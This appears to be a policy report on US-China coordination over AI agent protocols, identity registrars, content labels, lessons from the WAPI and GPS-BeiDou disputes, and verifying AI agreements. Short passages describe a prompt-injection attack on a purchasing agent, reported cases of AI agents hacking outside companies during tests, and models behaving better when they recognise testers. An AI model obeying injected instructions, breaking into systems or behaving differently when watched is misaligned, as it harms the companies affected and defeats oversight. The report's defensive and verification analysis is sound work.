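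If 20,000 sensors arrive instead of 2,000, both companies will check their records. A2A gives them a common task number and a history of status changes, but it does not specify how long they must keep this information or whether they must record who approved the order. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. The United States has no general equivalent.

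Both countries already have some law on liability for contracts made by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. China's E-Commerce Law likewise binds a company that makes a contract through an automated system. Both countries have also joined the UN convention on international sales of goods, which would govern this order unless the companies chose otherwise.

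None of these laws clearly settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake that no human would have made. A 2024 UN model law on automated contracting has a sensible rule. The supplier could not hold the pump maker to an action if the supplier should have realised that the pump maker could not reasonably have expected it. The rule might cover an order ten times larger than any before it. Neither country appears to have enacted the model law.

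### Who governs the protocols

| Protocol | What it covers | Who governs it | Chinese and American involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting an agent to tools and data | Agentic AI Foundation | American companies lead, and Chinese companies are members of the foundation |
| A2A | Passing work between agents | The same foundation, since August 2026 | Mostly American companies on the technical committee, with Huawei and Tencent among the users |
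| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Finding and identifying agents, and choosing how they communicate | An open-source project led by Chinese developers | Open to anyone |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Identity, discovery, interaction and use of tools | The Chinese government | More than 70 companies helped to write it |

Chinese and American companies both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, but at different levels. Its eight founding top-tier members were all American (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Huawei and Lenovo joined the next tier in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Alibaba joined it in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). MCP and A2A have separate technical committees, Forkast reports. *A2A v1.0 Is Here* (Dumbris, 2026) lists seven American companies and Germany's SAP as members of A2A's committee.

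Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but the Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020, and again in 2022, so that Americans could work with listed companies on technical standards without a licence. Huawei has also adopted A2A, the American protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call.

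The Chinese government still wants its own standard. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. Under the Chinese standard, a registrar verifies each agent, opens an account for it and issues it a unique code and credentials. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and the registrar can suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

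This is the main difference from A2A, which leaves each company to decide how to identify agents and whom to trust. A registrar makes it easier to trace a bad agent and cut it off. It could also let an official in Beijing cut off an American company's agent for reasons unrelated to safety.

The standard is voluntary for now, but the authorities plan to make the identity codes mandatory after trials, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. A foreign agent operating in China might then need a code. By late July the first batch of more than 2,000 codes had been issued, according to the financial news outlet Yicai, and Chinese officials planned to promote the standard in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

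ANP is a Chinese protocol that doesn't depend on a registrar. Each agent has an identifier that leads to a file on its owner's website. The identifiers follow a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards. The file contains a public key that other agents can use to check that a message came from that agent. Signed Agent Cards work in a similar way, so a bridge between ANP and A2A should be easier to build than one between A2A and the Chinese registrars.

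### Work in the standards bodies

The official bodies lag behind the companies. NIST, the American standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative this year to encourage "industry-led technical standards and protocols". It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, according to Captain Compliance. NIST's eventual guidance will be voluntary, so it could recommend, but not require, that American companies accept a foreign identity code.

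Chinese engineers have taken proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes gateways to register and authenticate agents. The team came from China Telecom, a Beijing university, a state-backed laboratory and a software company. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar proposal. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it, so these two are better evidence of Chinese interest than of international agreement.

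The W3C has a community group on agent protocols, which ANP's developers helped to start. Chinese and American engineers can both join, but its reports are not official W3C standards. The main joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also has Chinese and American members, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its best-known AI standards cover terminology and how companies manage AI, so they would not help the agents in Suzhou and Ohio exchange an order. SESEC thinks China will very likely refine its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

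The ITU has an initiative on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Its co-chair, Debora Comparin, told Chinese reporters in November that Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards, according to People's Daily Online. The ITU's members are governments, which suits Beijing. In July China's internet regulator called for international agent standards with broad participation by countries and for mutual recognition of protocols, in an initiative published by Yicai. Washington wants industry to lead, so it would more easily accept a technical agreement that companies reach and both governments then endorse than a new standard that governments negotiate at the ITU.

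### What happened at Wuzhen

China gave the subject a prominent place at its World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which ended on 5 November. The conference issued 18 proposals for open AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). One of its 27 smaller forums, on connecting agents, called for "open, non-discriminatory and transparent" international standards covering an agent's work from discovery to execution.

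Science and Technology Daily reports that the organisers also launched a platform to register agents' identities and look them up across different systems. Chen Liang, a vice president of the payments company Ant Group, said that identity, authorisation and responsibility should be part of every connection. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said it is hard to decide who is responsible because agents keep changing and can call on other agents.

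Twenty Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu, published a code of conduct at the same forum. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists the code's eight measures, which include better interoperability, security and protection of users. The signatories promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. An American company could probably agree to most of this, but the measures are too general for anyone to check whether it had complied. The new registry would be a better subject for talks, because the two sides could test whether an American system can look up a Chinese agent and get a reliable answer.

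### Labels for AI-made content

Labels for AI-made content raise some of the same problems in a simpler form. Since 1 September 2025, China has required companies that offer AI generation services to the public to label what their systems produce. Many outputs need a label that people can see or hear. On a picture, the height of the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side. A sound recording can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI". Each file must also contain a hidden label in its metadata, the information about the file that software can read.

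American companies such as Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA record describes how someone made or edited a file. It carries a digital signature and a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the file, the hash no longer matches, and software can warn the viewer.

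| | China's rules | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | AI services and platforms in China, by law | Companies that choose to |
| What the public sees | A prescribed label, with some exceptions | Whatever the app or platform decides to show |
| How the file records AI use | A code for "is", "may be" or "is suspected to be" AI-made | A description of the source, in a list of actions |
| How it identifies the maker | The provider's name or code and a content number | A signed certificate and a record number |
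| How it records later sharing or editing | The platform's name or code and its own number | Further signed records |
| Protection against tampering | A field that the provider may use for this | A required signature and hash |

Translating labels would work in the simplest case. If a picture's C2PA record shows that an American AI tool made it, a Chinese platform could mark it as AI-made in the hidden Chinese label and add the visible one. Translation would require knowing which C2PA descriptions count as AI generation under Chinese rules. A photograph with slight AI retouching might be hard to classify.

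The other direction is harder, because a C2PA signature shows who is vouching for a record. Suppose a picture from a Chinese service reaches an American platform with only the basic Chinese label. The platform can sign a new record stating that it found this label, but it cannot honestly claim to have observed the Chinese service making the picture. It would also need a way to express "is suspected to be", because recording a suspicion as a confirmed fact would be worse than leaving the label out. Platforms in China apply this code when they find signs of AI use but no hidden label or user declaration.

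The translator must therefore know who made each statement. The Chinese side could publish a list showing which company each provider code belongs to, and the companies could obtain certificates that C2PA software trusts. A service with users in both countries could then write both labels itself. It would have to add the Chinese label before signing the C2PA record, because if the file changed after signing, it might no longer match the hash.

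Content numbers could also compromise privacy, because a Chinese provider may be able to connect a number to a user's account. An American company would therefore be reluctant to pass such numbers on automatically. The translation could replace each number with a new one that reveals nothing about the user.

A screenshot usually loses the metadata under either system, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers can leave the labels out, so a missing label does not show that a picture is real. Still, reading labels across systems is practical. In May 2024, TikTok, then wholly owned by China's ByteDance, began to label some AI content automatically by reading C2PA records from other companies' tools.

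### Terms that negotiators could adopt

The two countries could share an agent identifier without creating a single world registry. Companies in both already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code created after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could identify the company behind a transaction. An agent's identifier could combine its owner's code with a number for the agent and an address where others can find its public key. Chinese registrars would accept this identifier for American agents, and American companies could use it to look up Chinese agents.

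The Ohio supplier would learn which company it was dealing with before checking the Entity List. American companies would not have to register every agent with a Chinese registrar, and Chinese exporters would find it easier to deal with American customers. Beijing would give up some control over foreign agents inside China, so it might accept the shared identifier only for trade between companies and keep its own code for services offered to the Chinese public, an exception it could write into the mandatory standard. The United States could begin with NIST guidance, without a new law. The identifier would show who owns an agent, but recognising it would not mean accepting the other country's safety tests.

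The second term would set out how to report and stop a misbehaving foreign agent. A2A lets a customer ask to cancel a task, but this does not help a company receiving thousands of unwanted requests. The company can block the agent, though the agent may move on to another company.

Under the agreement, the owner of every registered agent would name a contact available at all hours. A complaint would include the agent's identifier, the time and a sample of what it did. The owner would have an hour to stop the harmful activity or explain it. If the owner did not reply, the registrar or hosting company could suspend the agent's credentials for up to three days during an investigation. The governments would get involved only if this failed or the case was serious enough for the incident channel.

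A business could abuse the procedure by making false complaints about a competitor, and a government could use it to silence a foreign news service. The grounds for suspension should therefore be limited to a short list of technical conduct, such as using a false identity or entering computers without permission. A clause like this would also do little against an agent that gets access without valid credentials. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need valid credentials there, so suspending credentials would not have stopped them, and their developer had to shut them down.

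Shared log fields would help in both routine disputes and more serious cases. For each task, the two sides could record:

- the time, in one agreed time zone;
- both agents' identifiers and the task number;
- the person or company that authorised the task, and any spending limit;
- the action taken, the result and the version of the agent that took it.

Each company would keep its own log for six months and hand over only the entries for a disputed task. It would not have to reveal its prompts, its model's reasoning or its other customers. SESEC reports that China still intends to develop a standard for auditing agents, so the standard's drafters could adopt these fields before companies build their systems around different ones.

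China's Data Security Law limits how the logs could be used, because a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. The pump maker could probably show its supplier the record of their own order, but the FBI could not count on getting the same record. The clause should name a Chinese office that would answer such requests within a fixed time. Otherwise, American negotiators may believe they have secured access to evidence that the United States never receives.

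Large platforms in each country would read the other country's content label format, display a notice in their users' language and preserve the original record. China could do this by adding C2PA to the formats its platforms must look for. In the United States, the simplest route is a voluntary promise by the main platforms, because a federal law forcing them to display labels might face a First Amendment challenge. A California law is due to require large platforms, from January 2027, to look for widely adopted provenance formats from an established standards body, but it is unclear whether China's format would qualify.

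### Attacks, data and connections that already exist

The security objection applies mainly to agents. Suppose a supplier's reply contains a hidden instruction for the purchasing agent to attach its employer's customer list. A well-designed agent would ignore it, but some agents follow such instructions, and MCP may have given them access to the list. A common protocol would help an attacker send the same message to thousands of companies.

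Ordinary use could also reveal a great deal about companies. Purchase orders show what a factory is making and how quickly, and the operator of a central service that routed the orders could see which companies were dealing with each other. The Chinese standard includes message routing. Each government already fears that the other can compel companies to hand over such data. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang promised there to respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns, but also warned against a "digital iron curtain". The two governments may disagree about which concerns are legitimate.

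Supporters of common standards can reply that companies are connecting these systems anyway. Huawei and Tencent use an American-designed protocol, and Alibaba contributed a project to the Agentic AI Foundation in October, in the same batch as OpenAI and Anthropic. Refusing to negotiate would not undo any of this, and would leave each company to decide how to identify a foreign agent and whom to call when something went wrong. In an interview with China Daily (2026), the American technology entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani compared common AI standards to mobile roaming, which lets a traveller's phone work abroad because operators have agreed on common technical rules.

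The reply is right about the protocols, but Huawei's assistant and WeChat are both Chinese products, and their use of A2A does not show that Chinese agents already place many orders with American ones. An agreement could increase both that traffic and its risks. The comparison with roaming is also incomplete, because a foreign phone on an American network normally cannot read the operator's business files, while an agent that accepts outside instructions may be able to read its own company's.

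The objection is strongest against terms that would require a company to let foreign agents into its systems. Terms that require only an identifier, a log and a contact for complaints leave the company free to refuse any request. Negotiators could also limit the first agreement to ordinary trade, exclude defence systems and the controls of power grids or hospitals, and let agents connect directly instead of through a central router. The pump maker could also protect itself by giving its purchasing agent access only to the stock list and requiring a manager's approval for any order above $10,000.

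## Earlier disputes over compatible standards: wireless networks and satellite navigation

The two governments have negotiated over compatible technology before. They argued for most of a decade about WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. Meanwhile, their satellite navigation experts agreed, with little publicity, that the same receivers could use both America's GPS and China's BeiDou.

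### What WAPI did differently

Early Wi-Fi used a form of encryption called WEP, which attackers soon learned to break. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, writes the Wi-Fi standard, 802.11. It was still drafting a replacement for WEP, called 802.11i, when China issued its own, called WAPI, in May 2003. WAPI kept Wi-Fi's radio technology and changed only the security, meaning how a device and a network check each other's identity and encrypt what they send.

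Under WAPI, a laptop sends its digital certificate to the access point, the box that connects it to the network. The access point forwards this certificate and its own to a central authentication unit, which checks both and returns a signed result. If both are valid, the laptop and the access point agree on a key and encrypt their traffic with it. 802.11i offers several ways to check identities. For example, a company can keep using its employees' existing usernames and passwords, which a server checks before passing a key to the access point.

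Chinese engineers objected that in this arrangement the access point never proves its identity to the laptop, and that someone could steal the key on its way from the server. China's standards body was still making both points almost 20 years later. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group said in its response to China's ballot comments (2022) that the server is optional, that a laptop and an access point can check each other's certificates directly, and that the standard requires protection for any key in transit. WAPI was a reasonable answer to WEP, but the security case for preferring it to 802.11i was therefore much weaker. In *China's WAPI Policy*, Cromer (2005) found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure.

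### The demand for product designs

China planned to make WAPI compulsory for all wireless network equipment from December 2003. The encryption algorithm was secret, and the government gave it to only a few Chinese companies. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *2013 Report to Congress* puts the number at eleven, while Cromer mentions two dozen. The companies included Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo), according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

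Foreign manufacturers would have had to work through one of these companies and give it their products' technical specifications. Cisco, for example, might have had to show the design of a wireless router to Huawei, which made competing equipment. InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* quotes the head of an American industry group calling this "unacceptable".

In November 2003 Beijing postponed the deadline to June 2004. In March 2004 the State Department, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) reproduces part of it. The agencies argued that China would be the only country to impose a particular encryption standard on ordinary consumers, that its products would no longer match those sold elsewhere, and that forced technology transfer appeared to break its commitments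 to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply, and Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April.

The two governments settled the dispute on 21 April 2004, at the annual meeting of their Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade. According to USTR, China promised to suspend WAPI indefinitely as a mandatory standard, revise it based on comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international standards bodies' work on wireless encryption. It did not promise to abandon WAPI. American pressure was probably not the only reason China agreed. *China Bends on Wireless Encryption, Continues Chip Tax* (Berniker, 2004) reported from Beijing that the government was becoming more aware of technical problems at home.

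### The vote of 2006

China then submitted WAPI to ISO and the IEC. National standards bodies voted on WAPI and 802.11i at the same time, between October 2005 and March 2006. Under the rules in ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), a proposal needed 75 percent of all votes cast and two-thirds of the votes from the responsible committee's full members.

WAPI received 22 percent support and 802.11i received 86 percent, according to InformationWeek. A Chinese report, CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006), gives 8 votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. The percentages match these counts if 36 countries voted on WAPI and 28 on 802.11i.

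Some countries objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its algorithm. China declassified the algorithm only in January 2006, two months before voting ended, which left cryptographers little time to look for weaknesses. WAPI and the competing proposal, 802.11i, also changed the same parts of the Wi-Fi standard in contradictory ways, so ISO could not simply adopt both. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) adds that companies outside China had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device without success, while more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i.

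China had some reason to complain about the process. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group was promoting its own standard, and its *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) offered national bodies ready-made objections to attach to a vote against WAPI. Some voters remarked on the intense lobbying. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused the other side of spreading false information, but ISO and the IEC dismissed China's appeals. Lobbying probably did not decide the result, because if 36 countries voted, WAPI needed 27 votes and got eight.

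Some countries that voted for 802.11i still hoped to combine it with WAPI. New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could later be valuable additions to the international standard, and the IEEE offered to help incorporate them. China preferred a separate standard. *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), by the China National Body, said that China would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard and that more obstacles to WAPI would "hurt again the feeling of China". China resubmitted WAPI in 2009 and withdrew it in late 2011.

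### Two systems in one phone

By then Beijing had found another way to promote WAPI. China had never approved a mobile phone that could connect to the internet over Wi-Fi, so foreign companies had to disable the feature. Apple's first iPhones for the Chinese market, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi. That September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told American officials that it would approve Wi-Fi phones, but only if the phones also supported WAPI. The ministry acknowledged that no written rule required this. USTR reports that the ministry was still applying the requirement in 2011.

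Phone makers complied because they could support both systems. WAPI replaced only the security part of Wi-Fi, so a phone could use it on a Chinese network and ordinary Wi-Fi security everywhere else. CIO Australia reported in 2010 that Chinese regulators had cleared the radio frequencies of an apparent iPhone with WAPI, and Apple began selling iPhones with Wi-Fi in China later that year. By then the algorithm was public, so a foreign company no longer needed a Chinese competitor's help to include it. Few people seem to have used WAPI, but Beijing could still point to its presence in every approved phone.

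In 2004, American negotiators got China to suspend its mandate for wireless encryption, but five years later a Chinese phone-licensing office brought much of it back without publishing anything. China also weakened a promise it made at the same meeting to let phone companies choose their own third-generation (3G) technology. In 2006 it declared a Chinese system, TD-SCDMA, the national standard. In 2009 it licensed all three competing systems but gave TD-SCDMA special support. It promised neutrality again in 2010, but in 2013 it initially licensed only its preferred version of 4G.

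A Chinese encryption algorithm called ZUC caused less trouble. The international group that writes mobile phone standards approved it in 2011 as one option for 4G networks. Early the next year, according to American companies, Chinese officials indicated that only Chinese algorithms would be acceptable on China's 4G networks. In December 2012 China promised not to require any particular algorithm for commercial 4G equipment, and a year later it promised not to demand source code from companies applying for approval under the ZUC rules. The United States had no objection to a Chinese algorithm as an option, but it did object to China requiring one and to companies being forced to disclose secrets.

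### Two satellite systems, one receiver

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error in its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. If it also uses BeiDou, it must solve for the slight difference between the two systems' clocks as well, so it needs five satellites in total. On a street between tall buildings, a phone might receive signals from three GPS satellites and three BeiDou satellites, which is enough to work out its position only if it can use both systems together.

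Two satellite navigation systems are compatible if neither causes harmful interference to the other. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a stronger signal on the same frequency could drown them out. Compatible systems may still need separate receivers. They are interoperable if one receiver can use both and perform better than it would with either alone.

The operators of GPS and BeiDou began discussing compatibility in 2007, under the rules of the ITU, which coordinates radio frequencies. They finished in 2010, according to *U.S. Cooperation Efforts*, a page on the US government's GPS website. In *Joint Statement U.S.–China Civil Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Cooperation* (Ran and Hodgkins, 2014), the two governments set up regular meetings and a working group on civil uses. A subgroup on compatibility and interoperability met in Portland in September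 2016 and in Los Angeles in June 2017.

On 4 December 2017 the two sides published the *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability* (Ran and Turner, 2017). They confirmed that the systems were compatible and declared one pair of civil signals, GPS's L1C and BeiDou's B1C, interoperable, meaning that "users can receive better service by jointly using these civil signals" without a much more expensive or complicated receiver. Both signals are centred on 1575.42 megahertz, so a phone can receive them through the same antenna and radio circuit. They use different versions of a waveform that the United States and Europe had already agreed on for their own systems, so China could keep its own design as long as it was close enough to be interoperable.

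The timing also helped, because neither country had to protect millions of receivers already using its new signal. China had launched the first two satellites of its new global BeiDou constellation only a month earlier, and no GPS satellite broadcast L1C until after December 2018.

The statement does not mention the encrypted signals that each country reserves for its armed forces, and neither side had to reveal anything about them. The statement also did not change American licensing rules. RNT Foundation's *China, US Cooperate on SatNav* (2017) points out that receivers in the United States still needed official permission to use foreign navigation signals. Europe had applied in 2012 and was still waiting. Many phones used the Russian, Chinese and European signals anyway.

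### Agreement despite a ban on space cooperation

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has repeatedly renewed in annual spending laws, has severely restricted American space cooperation with China. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds for bilateral cooperation with China. Exceptions require either specific authorisation by Congress or a certification, made after consulting the FBI, that the activity would not give China sensitive technology.

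The navigation talks could continue because the amendment does not name the State Department, which led them. It also helped that the engineers needed to discuss only the signals that each country intended to broadcast worldwide. Both governments publish the technical descriptions that receiver makers need, and neither had to explain how it builds satellites.

The amendment applies beyond space, so it could also affect AI talks. It would complicate any joint project run by the White House science office, but it does not name the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

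### Why one agreement was easier

| | WAPI mandate | GPS and BeiDou |
|---|---|---|
| Who would gain | Mainly the Chinese companies with the algorithm | Users and receiver makers in both countries |
| What companies or governments had to disclose | Foreign product specifications, to competitors | Only the format of public signals |
| Technical body | ISO and the IEC, with the IEEE campaigning for its own standard | The ITU for frequencies, then a working group with members from both sides |
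| Whether outsiders could see compliance | Only in part, because the phone rule was unwritten | Yes, with an antenna |

The ITU mattered because it already had a procedure for resolving interference, which neither operator could have prevented alone. The governments also took part in the International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems (ICG), a UN-backed forum. In 2016 the ICG began a trial with a scientific network to monitor the satellites' performance independently. If either country had changed its signal, engineers anywhere could have recorded the change.

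In satellite navigation, each country kept its own system, and refusing to cooperate would have worsened service for its own users. With WAPI, most of Chinese companies' potential gains would have come at the expense of foreign competitors. The WAPI dispute eased once the algorithm was public and phones could support both WAPI and Wi-Fi, although American officials still objected to China making WAPI mandatory.

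### What carries over to agents and labels

Content labels are more like the navigation signals. Both countries' label formats are public, one file can carry both, and reading a label requires no access to the system that made the picture. An outsider could check a promise to preserve foreign labels by uploading a labelled picture to a platform and downloading it again. But the two governments have less reason to agree on labels. A badly planned BeiDou signal could have disrupted GPS, whereas American labels are not damaged when American platforms ignore Chinese ones. Anyone can also strip a label from a file, while a navigation signal comes directly from a satellite its operator controls.

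The agent protocols A2A and the Chinese-led ANP are public formats that any company can adopt, like the navigation signals. The Chinese registrars are more like WAPI's central authentication unit, and their identity codes may also become compulsory. American negotiators should therefore ask whether a foreign company could meet such a requirement using only published documents, without taking a Chinese partner or disclosing its designs. They should also ask Beijing to promise not to impose the codes through unwritten licensing conditions, since that is how WAPI returned.

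Companies could give an agent two identifiers, much as Apple put two security systems in one phone. But they would give up more independence than Apple did, because a Chinese registrar could suspend the agent's Chinese identifier and stop it from working with Chinese companies. Including WAPI in an iPhone did not let Chinese officials switch the phone off.

The comparison with satellite navigation is weakest on security. A phone using BeiDou only receives signals, so the satellite gets no information about the phone's owner. An AI agent has to send replies, which may reveal its company's business, and it can also spend money or follow a malicious instruction. The navigation working group never had to deal with such risks.

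The civil talks on satellite navigation also had more time than talks on AI agents would. They took more than three years to produce a page of conclusions, which was acceptable because navigation satellites stay in service for a decade or more. Agent protocols change faster, and A2A reached version 1.0 by the year after its launch. A US-China working group on agents would need to settle a narrow question, such as how an American system verifies a Chinese identity code, within months. It would also need to decide how much notice each side must give before changing the format.

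## How compliance could be checked

Anyone with an antenna can check that BeiDou satellites still broadcast the agreed signal. Some of the AI clauses would be almost as easy to check, because a breach would happen in public. Others concern events inside a company or an army, so the other government might not learn of a breach for months, if ever.

### What a breach would look like

| Clause | Breach | Who could see it | How soon |
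|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before access is cut | A government blocks a model without the promised warning | Every customer | The same day |
| No limits on ordinary models | A government restricts an exempt model | Its developer and customers | The same day, though the two sides may dispute the exemption |
| Limits on open-weight models | A developer publishes weights above the agreed level of ability | Anyone can see the release, but only testers can judge the level | Days to weeks |
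| Agent identifiers | A registrar refuses or suspends a valid foreign agent | The agent's owner | Minutes to hours |
| Content labels | A platform removes or ignores the other country's label | Anyone who uploads a labelled file | Minutes |
| Access for hospitals and banks | An institution searches software it does not own | The model's developer, from its logs | Hours to days |
| Distillation | A developer collects answers through false accounts | The American company sees the requests, but not the training | Days to months |
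| Sharing software flaws | A government or developer holds back a notice | Its own staff, or victims if attackers use the flaw | Months or never |
| Incident channel | A government does not report an incident | The company responsible, and perhaps the victim | Days to never |
| Tests before release | A developer submits a different model from the one it releases | The developer, and testers who can compare the two | At release, or never for a closed model |
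| Human involvement in military decisions | An AI system acts without a human | The armed force that uses it | Possibly never |
| A promise to declare unreleased models | A developer trains one in secret | Its staff, and perhaps intelligence agencies | Months or never |

A public breach can still be hard to prove, because testers may need weeks to measure a new model's abilities and the two sides may disagree about which tests to use.

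Outsiders often learn of AI incidents only when someone discloses them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a series of disclosures this summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outsiders during tests. Anthropic announced its own cases, but news organisations revealed Meta's and reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a second company. A Chinese engineer or journalist would run a much greater risk by publishing such a story. Beijing could therefore learn of unreported American incidents more easily than Washington could learn of Chinese ones.

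There is no visible way to check compliance with the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A drone strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved the target. An army could log each approval, but an adversary inspecting the log would learn how the army fights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, but says verification could be possible for data centres within a few years of serious effort.

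### Four questions for an inspector

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the developer describe its declared models and their uses truthfully? Do those models and uses follow the rules? Is a known data centre also doing undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that check. For example, an excellent test of a declared model will not catch a second model in a hidden data centre.

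Testing public products covers little of this. Baker and colleagues note that it would miss private uses, such as a model running cyberattacks, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and show them better behaviour. Their own methods cover work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they could miss a small team running a copied model.

The US and China could check some clauses without answering all four questions. They would need to answer only the first to check that a released model is the one that passed a test. None of the clauses on access, copying, testing or compatibility forbids training, so searching for hidden data centres would matter mainly for checking a promise to declare unreleased models or a later agreement to slow development.

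Researchers from both countries have begun to discuss the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), Chinese and Western researchers group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and acknowledge that they vary in maturity.

| Tool | State of development | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|
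| Fingerprint of published weights | In everyday use | Whether two files are identical |
| Fingerprint of a closed model, with reruns | Pilot | Whether sampled answers came from the tested model, and when the model changed |
| Tests inside sealed hardware | Chips on sale and a pilot completed, but probably not secure against a state | A score, or just "pass" or "fail" |
| Tamper-evident company log | In everyday use for other purposes | The entries it asks to see |
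| Fingerprints of all data-centre traffic | Design | The amount of traffic, and the results of sampled checks |
| Power sensors on chips | Laboratory prototype | When a chip is busy, and roughly with what kind of work |
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | The site's location, size and equipment |

### Matching the released model to the tested one

A model's cryptographic fingerprint is a hash, like the one in a C2PA content label. If the developer changes a single weight, the hash changes completely, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, the check has three steps:

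1. The testers calculate the hash of the weights they receive and publish it with their results.
2. The developer releases the weights.
3. Anyone who downloads the weights calculates the hash again and compares the two.

At 500 megabytes per second, a computer can read K3's 2.8 terabytes in about an hour and a half. Compressing the weights or correcting a minor fault also changes the hash, so a mismatch does not prove bad faith. The clause should require the developer to declare any such change and let the testers repeat some tests.

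Customers never receive the weights of a closed model, so they cannot compute the hash themselves. The developer could give the testers the right hash and then serve a different model. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep records of prompts and answers. The testers would choose some at random, and a separate, secured computer would run the same prompts through the weights that match the hash. The main technical difficulty is that different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word in an answer even when the model is the same.

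*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo has an interest in the technology's success. The paper also describes Lucid Computing, a start-up that lets a government-funded team attack its test racks and publish the results, including failures. Negotiators should learn more from these attacks than from a demonstration by the builder.

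Another approach would replace the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that certain weights produced an answer without revealing anything else about them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an event in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and other methods. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for a frontier model.

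### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine their secrets without showing them to each other. The developer could keep its weights private while the testers kept their questions private. Baker and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. Both sides read the program that will run the test and approve it.
2. The chip starts only with approved system software, a feature called secure boot.
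3. The developer sends encrypted weights and the testers send encrypted questions. Only the approved program on that chip can unlock them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.
5. The chip adds a digital signature, which shows that the result came from the approved program.

The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, so the procedure works between parties that broadly trust each other. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. The US and China would also have to agree on a supplier. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions, but a Chinese developer would hesitate to put its weights in an American chip, and American testers would doubt a signature from a Huawei chip. The two countries could run the test on both companies' chips. Someone would then have to corrupt two rival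 products in the same way to produce a false score, but the developer's weights could leak from either one.

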